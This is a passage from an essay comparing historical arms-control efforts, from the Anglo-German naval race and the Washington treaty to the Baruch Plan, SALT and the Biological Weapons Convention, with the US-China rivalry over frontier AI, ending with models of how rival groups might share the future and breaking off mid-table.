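In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin to seek a settlement. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted one too. He thought the naval programme was the main obstacle to good relations with Britain, and he wanted Britain to stay out of any war between Germany and France or Russia. Britain wanted Germany to accept British superiority at sea and build fewer ships, and was prepared to support German colonial claims in return.

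Bethmann Hollweg proposed that if either country became "entangled" in a war, the other should observe "benevolent neutrality". Haldane could not accept this, because Britain might then have to stand by while Germany defeated France and occupied the French ports across the Channel. He offered a promise that Britain would not make or join an unprovoked attack on Germany, which was much less than Bethmann Hollweg needed.

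Tirpitz meanwhile had a new navy law ready and would agree only to delay parts of it. Haldane warned that Britain would start two ships for every one Germany added. Kaiser Wilhelm II gave Haldane a confidential copy of the bill, which he took home unread. The Admiralty then found that the bill provided for large increases in submarines, small craft and crews as well as battleships.

The two sides kept exchanging drafts for weeks. *The Naval Question in Anglo-German Relations, 1912–1914* (Langhorne, 1971) considers Britain's final wording a real concession and the closest Britain would come to neutrality, but Bethmann Hollweg rejected it on 18 March as worthless for his purpose. In a wartime speech, reproduced on the military history site The Lonsdale Battalion, the British prime minister, Asquith, said that Germany had demanded an absolute pledge. *Anglo-german Relations Prior to the Great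 War*, a thesis on the mission, disputes this, arguing that Bethmann Hollweg came to accept an exception that would have let Britain help a country that Germany attacked. Even with that exception, the two governments would have had to agree during a crisis on who the aggressor was.

The exchange was also lopsided. Germany would have given up ships that took about three years to build in return for a promise that Britain could break in a day. Britain would have had to loosen its ties with France to save money in a race it was already winning.

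On the day of Bethmann Hollweg's refusal, Churchill, who by then ran the navy, publicly proposed a "naval holiday". If Germany built none of the three ships it planned for 1913, Britain would drop the five it would otherwise build in reply. The proposal would have kept Britain's lead intact, and Germany turned it down. Langhorne cites a British attaché's report that German politicians had convinced the public of the need for a navy of a certain size by a date fixed in law, so that going back was "practically a constitutional impossibility". Tirpitz had put the programme into law to protect it from his own parliament, and this also made it very hard to give up in negotiations.

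The two navies were close to agreeing on numbers. Churchill had spoken of 16 British ships to 10 German ones, and in February 1913 Tirpitz said he could accept that. Against a British fleet of 48, that ratio would have given Germany 30 ships, compared with 32 under his old ratio of two German ships to three British. But the governments still disagreed about whether to count ships paid for by British colonies, and the Foreign Office distrusted the whole approach. Eyre Crowe, one of its senior officials, had written a month earlier that Germany's real policy was to separate Britain from France and Russia.

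### Did the race cause the war?

Bönker argues that Britain had won the race almost as soon as it began, and that the race did not cause the decision for war in 1914. The timing supports him, since Britain and Germany worked together to contain the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913, and by the summer of 1914 they had drafted an agreement on colonies and railways. The war then began with a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Many historians of the Royal Navy go further and think British policy before 1914 was less concerned with Germany than people used to believe.

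Bönker nevertheless argues that the race contributed indirectly to the outbreak of war. Losing it added to German leaders' panic that their country was declining as a world power, which made them more willing to gamble in July 1914. It also led many people in Britain to see Germany as an enemy. More concretely, the race affected where fleets were stationed. In 1912 Britain moved ships from the Mediterranean to the North Sea to face Germany, while France moved its main fleet to the Mediterranean. The two countries had no formal alliance, but the British government now felt some responsibility for the French coast.

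Historians also disagree about whether a settlement was ever possible. Röhl (2014) argues in *Doomed to failure* that the Haldane talks revealed the fundamental reasons for the antagonism: Germany wanted to lead the continent, and Britain wanted to prevent any one power from doing so. Niall Ferguson puts more of the blame on Britain, which was strong enough at sea to offer little. These accounts are more compatible than they seem, since a country that is winning a race has less reason to make concessions to end it.

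### The Washington treaty

Germany lost its fleet with the war, but by 1921 a new race was under way. The United States was building 16 capital ships under its 1916 programme. Japan wanted a modern fleet of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, and its navy was taking about a third of the national budget. Britain had ordered four very large battle cruisers in reply.

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington that November by reading out a list of ships to destroy. He offered to scrap 30 American capital ships, half of them new ones still under construction, and asked Britain to scrap 19 and Japan 17. Together they came to nearly 1.9 million tons. The treaty that five countries signed in February 1922 kept most of his plan and set these limits on the total tonnage of each navy:

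| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions nobody could start one for ten years. The US Navy sank one of its unfinished battleships, the Washington, as a gunnery target.

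Britain had the largest navy in the world but gave up its claim to superiority without resistance. It owed the United States more than $4 billion, and its ships were mostly older than the ones the Americans were building. Parity was probably better than anything Britain could have got by competing. Britain could also accept parity with the United States, as it never could with Germany, because enmity between the two countries, in the race models' sense, was low, and few people in London expected a war.

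Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, observes that arms control generally does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful. The Washington Naval Treaty is a partial exception, since it limited the United States, whose industry could have outbuilt everyone. But Congress did not want to pay for the ships, so Hughes was trading away a fleet that the navy might never have received.

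Japan was harder to satisfy because its naval planners believed they needed a fleet with 70 per cent of America's strength, rather than 60, to defend Japanese waters. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60 if it had to. Japan accepted that figure after the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, which made it harder to attack Japan. It also kept the Mutsu, a nearly finished battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, thought Japan would lose a building race with the United States anyway.

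The powers also settled some political disputes at the same conference. One agreement replaced the alliance between Britain and Japan, which had worried the Americans. Another committed nine countries to respect China's independence. Before the war, Haldane and Bethmann Hollweg had tried to trade a political promise for limits on shipbuilding, but they could not agree on the promise.

### What inspectors did not need to see

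The treaty did not provide for inspections. Building a battleship took years, occupied a slipway in a known yard and employed thousands of people, so attachés and newspapers could count new ones well before they were ready to fight. A secret battleship would also have been of little use without crews and exercises.

A navy could hide the weight of its ships more easily than their number. The treaty precisely defined a ship's tonnage as its weight when crewed and ready for sea but without fuel, yet foreign observers could only estimate it. Japan and Italy both built cruisers well over their declared weight. British officers discovered that one Italian cruiser, the Gorizia, was overweight when she came into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936 after an explosion. After the limits ended, Japan went much further and built two battleships of more than 60,000 tons behind screens. American intelligence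 underestimated the size of their guns for much of the Second World War.

### The move to cruisers

The Washington treaty set no total for cruisers, smaller warships used for scouting and for protecting or attacking trade. It only limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Every navy soon wanted ships of that maximum size, and the competition moved to cruisers. The treaty set no totals for submarines or destroyers either.

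The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva in 1927 to agree on limits for cruisers, but failed. Britain said it needed 70 cruisers, most of them small, to guard its long trade routes. The Americans had few overseas bases and wanted fewer, larger ships with heavier guns. Britain and the United States were unlikely to fight each other, but they could not agree on a formula, partly because admirals did much of the negotiating. American shipbuilders had also paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to work against a deal.

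Politicians took more control of the talks in London in 1930, and the resulting treaty allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12, while letting Britain have more light cruisers. It also limited destroyers, capped each of the three countries' submarines at 52,700 tons, and extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936. France and Italy could not agree on a ratio between their own fleets and stayed out of these limits.

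The shift in competition had also helped to develop the aircraft carrier, which replaced the battleship. The Washington treaty let navies convert some of the hulls they would otherwise have scrapped into carriers. Japan converted the Akagi and the Kaga, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

### Why the limits ended

Many Japanese officers had never accepted the ratio, which they saw as a national insult and a military danger. The 1930 treaty split the navy into a "treaty faction" and a "fleet faction". A nationalist shot Hamaguchi Osachi, the prime minister who had forced the treaty through, and Hamaguchi died of his wounds the next year. In 1931 the Japanese army seized Manchuria in north-eastern China. Opponents of the treaties gradually took over the navy's leadership.

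In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It demanded equality at the next conference and walked out in January 1936 when the others refused. That March, Britain, the United States and France signed a weaker treaty that limited the size of ships but not their number. The old limits expired on the last day of 1936.

### Cost, counting and aims

In both periods, rivals could count each other's expensive ships. This made a treaty without inspectors possible, but it gave no one a reason to sign one, and the scare of 1909 showed how much a country could still misjudge a rival's shipbuilding. An AI project is harder for rivals to observe than a hull on a slipway, and in that respect it is more like Krupp's gun orders.

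The cost of battleships gave every government a reason to negotiate, but its effect depended on who expected to win the race. Before 1914 Britain could outbuild Germany at a price its voters would accept, so it did not need to promise neutrality in exchange for limits on German shipbuilding. In 1921 the United States could have won the race but did not want to pay for it, and Britain knew it could not keep its lead.

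Domestic politics determined whether leaders could accept an available bargain. Bethmann Hollweg wanted a deal but could not overrule Tirpitz. Katō Tomosaburō had enough authority over his navy to accept 60 per cent, but his successors lost that authority.

The clearest difference is what the countries wanted the ships for. Britain and the United States had no quarrel that either would fight over, but Britain and Germany did, and a ratio of 16 to 10 could not settle it. Japan kept to the battleship limits while its government was willing to accept American power in the Pacific, and left the treaty once it was determined to expand in China. The treaty slowed battleship construction for about 14 years, but it could not make Japan's aims compatible with those of the other signatories.

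Several of these conditions changed together, so two cases are not enough to show how much each one mattered. The governments of 1921 had also just come through a war that killed about ten million soldiers, and the history of battleships alone cannot show whether they would have agreed to scrap so many ships without that war.

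## Cold War technologies: which rivalries were limited, and why

In 1946, just after the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on any limits to atomic weapons. In 1972, after a quarter of a century of hostility, they signed two agreements limiting missiles. A recent catastrophe is therefore not enough to produce a deal. The two governments also did not need to agree about how people should live. The United States supported elections and private property, the Soviet Union supported state ownership under a single party, and each still expected its system to outlast the other's.

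### The plan to give the atom to the United Nations

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee to work out how the world could control atomic energy. Its leaders were his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, who had run a federal power agency. Their advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, doubted that inspections would be enough. The same uranium can feed a power station or a weapon, so an inspector would find it hard to tell an honest plant from a dishonest one. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed a different system:

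1. A new United Nations body would own all the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb.
2. States could run power stations, but only on fuel that the UN body had treated to make it useless for weapons. (Experts then believed that this was possible, but it isn't.)
3. The UN body would spread its plants among several countries. If one country seized the plants on its soil, its rivals would have similar plants on theirs.
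4. The United States would hand over its knowledge, factories and bombs in stages.

The third point addressed the commitment problem. A country that broke its promise would gain only a short lead, so the others had less need to trust it. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. In June Baruch told the UN that it faced a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had toughened the proposal so that violators would face swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack, which no country could veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union would also have to begin by letting others survey its uranium, while the United States kept its bombs.

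Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, recognized that the American plan was one-sided. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, its secrecy about its research and about its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue negotiating. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with an equally one-sided plan. It required all states to destroy their atomic bombs within three months, though only the United States had any, and left each state to punish violations under its own laws. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan. The plan failed because the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

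### Why the plan failed

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) is the fullest analysis of the failure for people interested in AI. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the failure. One was the order of the stages, since whoever disclosed or disarmed first would be worse off if the process then stopped. Another was a conflict between inspection and security. The Soviet atomic programme was safe from American bombers mainly because the Americans didn't know where it was, and inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington would have learned its location.

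Stalin probably would not have accepted any plan. After Hiroshima he had committed himself fully to building a bomb, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and had known that Truman would not either.

American support was weak as well. Many officials wanted the bomb to make up for their small army in Europe, and they expected to be the only ones with it for many years. In 1948 General Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following year. If American officials had known how short their monopoly would be, they might have offered more to avoid an arms race.

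Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. They think it would have taken very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two countries of roughly equal strength. They also warn that they had many more American sources than Soviet ones, and that this is a single case whose outcome one large shock could have changed.

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it could not turn that lead into control of the world. This history also bears on the fear that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else. Byrnes found that the bomb did not help him much in negotiations. Several generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it built its own bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted America to threaten war. But the American public was tired of fighting, and the Soviet army could have overrun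 western Europe. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947, and military planners did not know where to aim. Superintelligence might be much more useful to its owner than those bombs were, but a government would still have to work out how to use it.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 led some American scientists, above all Edward Teller, to call for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. In October the government's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against it. Six of the eight who attended thought the United States should never build such a weapon, because its atomic bombs could already deter an attack.

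The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested asking other countries to join a pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because nobody could be sure that such a bomb would work without testing it, and other countries would probably detect the test from a distance. The Americans had just discovered the Soviet atomic test from radioactive dust in the air.

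Truman never made the offer. On 31 January 1950 he met for about seven minutes with the three officials he had asked for advice. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, heard that they could, and said that in that case the United States had no choice. The Americans tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the explosion was about 700 times as large as Hiroshima's. The Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon that used some of the same physics in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

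It is unclear whether Stalin would have accepted the pledge. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident, thought Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity. His testimony is good evidence against giving up the weapon alone, and Soviet scientists were already working on one before Truman decided. It is weaker evidence against Fermi and Rabi's proposal, because the United States could have continued its calculations and built the bomb if Moscow refused. The United States would have lost little by making the offer, and it is a pity that it did not.

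### The missile agreements of 1972

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after a surprise attack. They began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969, and President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side's defences against missiles to 100 interceptors around its capital and 100 around one field of missile silos. The argument for limiting defences was that they would lead the other side to build more warheads. Suppose a country believes it must be able to land 200 warheads on its rival to deter an attack. The rival then builds 400 interceptors, each with an even chance of stopping one warhead. The country can restore its threat by building 200 more warheads. Both have then spent heavily, and about 200 warheads would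 still get through. When Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin answered angrily that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later his government signed the treaty. It may have accepted the argument, or feared that the Americans would build better defences.

The other agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) reproduces its text, which allowed each side the following:

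| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers on land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launchers on submarines, at most | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, at most | 44 | 62 |

A country had to dismantle an equal number of older launchers to reach the maximum for submarines. The Soviet Union ended up with more launchers, but the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* explains that the agreement did not count bombers, of which the United States had more, and that American missiles carried more warheads.

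Neither agreement provided for inspectors. An official account at Atomic Archive describes intensive research into ways of checking compliance without entering the other country. The agreements relied on "national technical means", mainly satellite photographs. Each side promised not to hide its missiles deliberately and not to interfere with the other's means of checking. In a letter to Nixon, the Department of State (1972) explained that this would rule out interfering with a satellite in orbit. A joint commission would deal with suspicions, so that either side could explain a strange photograph before the other concluded that it had cheated.

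The negotiators set limits that satellites could check. They counted launchers instead of missiles because silos are large and take a long time to dig. They also agreed not to enlarge any silo by more than 10 to 15 per cent, since a larger silo might hold a larger missile. The Americans wanted to ban missiles on trucks or trains, which are hard to find, but the Soviet Union refused, and the negotiators postponed the question.

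Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads. Both countries fitted more of their missiles with several warheads, so the number of warheads kept rising for years while the number of launchers hardly changed. Navies had made a similar shift in the 1920s, from battleships to cruisers.

### What had changed since 1946

An arms control agreement in 1946 would have required the United States to give up a weapon that the Soviet Union did not have. By 1972 both countries had so many nuclear weapons that neither could gain much from a few hundred more. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can retaliate after any attack. In the terms of the race models, enmity was still high, but being ahead mattered much less.

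Satellites had meanwhile eased the conflict between inspection and security. They revealed where the silos were, but this was less dangerous than it would have been in 1946 because missiles hidden in submarines would survive an attack on the silos. The Cuban crisis of 1962 had badly frightened the American and Soviet governments. In 1963 they set up a direct line between their capitals and agreed with Britain to ban all nuclear tests except those underground.

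The 1972 agreements also attempted much less than the 1946 plan, which would have put an entire industry under a world authority. They mostly barred each country from adding to what it had. American politics helped too, because many senators doubted that a missile shield would work. In 1969 the Senate approved money for one by a single vote.

### What is left of the limits

The limits grew stronger for a time. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, who wanted to end the rivalry, accepted inspectors at missile sites, and later treaties cut both arsenals deeply. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today.

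Most of the limits have since disappeared. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, and now plans interceptors on the ground and in space. In May 2026 Russia and China jointly declared that this plan threatened stability (Gulf Today, *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit*, 2026). New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Advance.hr, *Kremlj traži hitne nuklearne pregovore*, 2026) until it expired in February 2026. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, point out that the world has no enforceable limits on nuclear arsenals for the first time since the 1970s.

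Part of the reason is that China is building a third large arsenal. Kroenig and Marine cite a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035, and the American government wants any new agreement to include it. Trump turned down Russia's offer to keep to New START's limits for another year, according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial that criticises him for it. In November 2026 the presidents of all three countries met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limits. An analyst quoted in Cole's *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (2026) thinks that China avoided committing itself to three-way negotiations it considers unfair.

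One proposal for that dialogue would reuse the method of 1972. *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) suggests that the United States, Russia and China each promise to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and bombers. At the last count the United States had 659 and Russia 540, and Lewis puts China at about 492, so none of them would have to scrap any. Satellites could count them. A limit on warheads would matter more, but checking it would take inspections beyond any that China has accepted.

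### A ban without inspectors

In 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. Three years later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making or keeping them. Countries may still keep dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

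Trager explains that governments could ban biological weapons without monitoring because some powerful countries thought them less effective than other weapons they had. Germs act slowly, are hard to aim, and can infect the army that uses them. The later ban on chemical weapons does provide for monitoring, since those are more useful on a battlefield.

The Soviet Union evidently saw more value in biological weapons. Soon after signing, it began a large expansion of its programme, much of it inside an organisation called Biopreparat that officially made medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but had little idea of the programme's size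 until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

Distrust helped to keep the Soviet biological weapons programme going. Ken Alibek, one of its managers, later said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and changed his mind only when he visited their old sites in 1991 and found them abandoned. Inspections might have reassured him earlier, but they would also have exposed the Soviet programme, which is presumably why his government did not want them.

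The Biological Weapons Convention may have done some good even though the Soviet Union violated it. Trager notes that only Syria has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and that scientists could not admit to working on them. A country that cannot admit to having a weapon can do little to frighten a rival with it. But Trager concedes that nobody can know what countries would have built without the ban. The Soviet violation is a serious warning for AI, because a data centre running permitted software looks much like one training a forbidden model, just as a laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons.

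### The race to the Moon

In May 1961 President Kennedy set the United States the goal of landing a man on the Moon within the decade. In June he suggested to Khrushchev that their countries go together, and Khrushchev declined. Kennedy proposed a joint mission publicly in September 1963, asking the UN why a flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition". The Soviet government gave no official answer, and Kennedy was assassinated two months later. Congress meanwhile barred NASA from paying for a joint landing without congressional consent.

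Khrushchev's son Sergei said in the 1990s that his father had first refused to work with the Americans in space because it would have shown them how weak the Soviet missile force was, but had been coming round to the idea. A son's memory, more than thirty years later, is not strong evidence, but the motive is plausible because the rockets that carried astronauts were closely related to those that carried warheads.

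The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for space before either had landed a person on the Moon. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the Moon or any other part of space as territory, or to put nuclear weapons in orbit. Whichever country lost the race to the Moon therefore knew that the winner could not legally keep it out. Both sides gave up rather little by agreeing not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, since a warhead there is harder to control than one in a silo. The Soviet Union still deployed a missile designed to travel part of the way round the Earth, which American officials accepted as allowed under the treaty because it would not complete an orbit.

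American astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, while the Soviet Moon rocket failed in all four of its test flights. The Soviet government denied ever having been in the race, and many people in the West believed this until the truth came out twenty years later. This is a reason not to rule out a secret Chinese programme to build superintelligence, although data centres are harder to hide than the purpose of a rocket.

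At the Moscow summit of 1972, the two governments also agreed on a joint flight, and in July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz. Engineers from both countries had designed a docking system in which either craft could take the active role, so neither had to be the passive partner. The flight was friendly but had little lasting effect. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan four years later, and large-scale cooperation in space did not begin until the 1990s. The flight does not show that Kennedy's offer could have succeeded, because by 1975 the Moon race was over and neither side had to give up a chance of winning it to cooperate.

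### The cases beside AI

The table gives rough judgements of how these cases and the naval races compare with AI. It leaves out the German bomb and the missile gap because nobody negotiated over limits in either.

| Case and result | Parties | Builders | Visibility | Ease of counting | Expected gain from winning first | Harm to the winner itself | Room for compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
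| Battleships to 1914: no limits | 2 | States and private yards | High | Good for hulls, poor for guns | Medium | Cost | Little |
| Battleships, 1922: treaty | 5 | States and private yards | High | Good | Small | Cost | Much |
| Atomic bomb, 1946: no limits | 2 | States | Low | Poor | Large | Later arms race | Little |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950: no offer | 2 | States | Tests only | Poor | Large | Later arms race | Unknown |
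| Missiles, 1972: agreements | 2 | States and contractors | High | Good for launchers, poor for warheads | Small | Retaliation | Some |
| Biological weapons, 1972: treaty, then cheating | 3 main ones | States | Low | Poor | Small, most thought | Outbreaks at home | Much, on paper |
| Moon race: rules, then a joint flight | 2 | States and contractors | High for launches | Good | Prestige | Cost | Some |
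| Frontier AI, 2026: undecided | 2 leading states, several firms | Mostly firms | High for data centres, low for abilities | Partial for chips, poor for abilities | Enormous, some believe | Possible loss of control | Disputed |

AI has more in common with the atomic and hydrogen bombs than with the missiles of 1972, because its abilities are hard to see and many people expect the winner to gain a great deal. It differs from all the other cases in that its builders say they could lose control of it, whereas a bomb does nothing until somebody uses it. This difference could help limit the rivalry, because a government that takes the danger seriously has a reason to slow down even if it is winning. So far, many officials do not take it seriously.

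### Objections to learning from history

People compare AI with the cases they remember, and they remember arms races because those are dramatic. Few have heard of the 1977 treaty against using the weather as a weapon or the 1995 ban on lasers made to blind soldiers. Counting such agreements would make restraint look more common, though mostly for weapons that few armies wanted. But the past that people can study also looks safer than it was, because if the Cuban missile crisis had ended in nuclear war, hardly anybody would be left to compare it with AI.

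Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of seven possible causes. The 1972 missile agreements coincided with good satellites, roughly equal arsenals and modest aims, and we can't test whether they would have been reached without one of these conditions. Writers also keep drawing on the same few cases. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* (1972) drew lessons from the plan's failure in 1946 for the next round of missile talks. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) draws lessons from the same failure for superintelligence, including that partial, targeted measures may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. The missile agreements support this conclusion better than the Baruch Plan does, since Stalin would probably have rejected a partial measure too.

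AI's civilian uses are a bigger problem for the comparison. In 1946 there were no atomic power stations, and states owned nearly all the important nuclear technology. Later limits on missile silos took little away from civilians. AI already does useful work throughout the economy, private firms build most of it, and the chips that would train a forbidden model also run permitted ones. Limits on AI would therefore sacrifice more civilian benefits, and inspectors would see trade secrets as well as military ones. Zaidi and Dafoe include most of these differences in a long list of reasons for caution. But civilian uses also give rivals benefits to share. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed using atomic power this way, although there was little to share at the time.

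The hardest difference to overcome is that nobody can see a point at which more capable AI stops being useful. The missile agreements depended on such a point. If there is none for AI, a government that is slightly behind will always have a reason to continue. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would still protect their owners from a superintelligent rival. This offers some hope, because a country could accept coming second if it believed that nobody could conquer it.

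Agreement on AI is easier in some ways than agreement on nuclear weapons was in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did then, and that their interests are less opposed. Relations between the United States and China have been poor since 2021, but their economies are still far more connected than the American and Soviet ones were. However, everyone at the 1946 talks had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and AI has caused nothing comparable. It would be foolish to wait for such a disaster before seeking agreement.

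Given these objections, we can't predict that AI will follow any one of these cases. Still, two governments with opposed visions of society, each ready to destroy the other, made deals and mostly kept the ones they could check. That record doesn't support the view that the United States and China must first agree on what AI is for. The failure of the Baruch Plan in 1946 also remains a practical warning about who has to reveal what first. A proposal that asks the weaker side to open its laboratories while the stronger side keeps its lead will probably be rejected, as Baruch's was.

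The timing of an arms agreement may matter as much as its terms. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits when neither side had a weapon yet, as with weapons in orbit, or when both had many, as with missiles. They did not agree on limits while one was ahead and the other was catching up, which is roughly where the United States and China stand with AI. Britain and the United States did agree to limit battleships in that position in 1922, but neither expected to fight the other.

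## How groups with different goals could share the future

The treaties of 1922 and 1972 limited what rivals could build, but each rival still wanted to win. Another way to reduce the danger is to make losing easier to accept. A group that expected to live tolerably well in a future shaped by its rival would have less reason to attack or to neglect safety. In the race models, its enmity would be lower, even if it still disagreed with its rival about what AI is for.

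### A design that gives nobody a reason to fight

Before he campaigned to stop superintelligence, Yudkowsky tried in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) to find a goal for it that people would not fight over. He uses "volition" to mean what a person would want with better information. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is to have box B. The superintelligence would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be. It would act only where those wishes agreed, and the programmers' opinions would count no more than anyone else's.

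To test the idea, Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who can build a superintelligence but fear getting it wrong. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew with the same job. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an. The best advice he might accept is to allow for his own errors and consult all of humanity, so they decide to do the same. Yudkowsky also imagines Dennis, who thinks he should own the world. Only Dennis would recommend that, so a programmer who ignores self-serving advice can ignore his.

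The plan works only for people who admit they could be wrong. Yudkowsky sets aside the Dennises and the reckless, asks whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over, and says he doesn't know. The imaginary terrorists also accept the plan because they expect a wiser humanity to embrace Islam. Yudkowsky would not want them to learn in advance that everyone will end up an atheist, in case they interfered. A believable forecast of the result could therefore restart the fight. Hibbard's early *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) objected that the plan discounts the politics that come before superintelligence.

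People's wishes may also diverge. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot will still be close together after 10 metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. People today agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Yudkowsky's AI would do less when people disagreed, and would shut down safely if humanity's wishes were too chaotic to work out. In a later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he recommends the idea only to someone "extremely confident" that they can give an AI such a complicated goal.

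The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a simpler rule, the "common good principle", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he wants people to agree to it early, while nobody knows who would gain most from sharing. A commenter replied that everyone would support the principle beforehand, but whoever gained the lead would then refuse to share. The principle is also so vague that almost any project could claim to follow it. OpenAI, for example, says its mission is to benefit all of humanity, but its rivals still distrust it.

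### Splitting instead of fighting

A group may prefer to share for selfish reasons. Suppose two equally strong groups can either fight for all the resources of the future or split them evenly. The winner of a fight gets everything, worth 1, and the loser gets nothing, so fighting is worth 0.50 to each on average. If the groups value a share at its square root, so that each further gain matters less, half is worth 0.71 and splitting is much better. If value is proportional to the share, half is worth 0.50, the same as fighting. But if fighting also carries a 10 per cent chance of ruin for both sides, its value falls to 0.45, and even these groups do better by splitting.

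How easily they reach a deal still depends on what they value. With that risk of ruin, two groups that value resources by their square root would each rather take any share above about 20 per cent than fight, so they could agree on any split from 20–80 to 80–20. Groups that value resources in proportion to the amount would each need at least 45 per cent, so a small disagreement about which is stronger could prevent a deal.

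Most people are more like the square-root group when it comes to money, since each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, think the same is true of power, because most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten lives. Governments and ideological movements may want more without limit, even if their members don't. Individuals could also want more if resources bought extra years of life instead of entertainment they have no time for.

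A believable promise to share would make a race safer too. The table applies the 2013 race model to two teams that promise to give the loser a fixed share. It assumes that neither team knows who is ahead and that μ, the importance of capability, is 1.

| Loser's share | Enmity, square-root value | Risk of disaster | Enmity, proportional value | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
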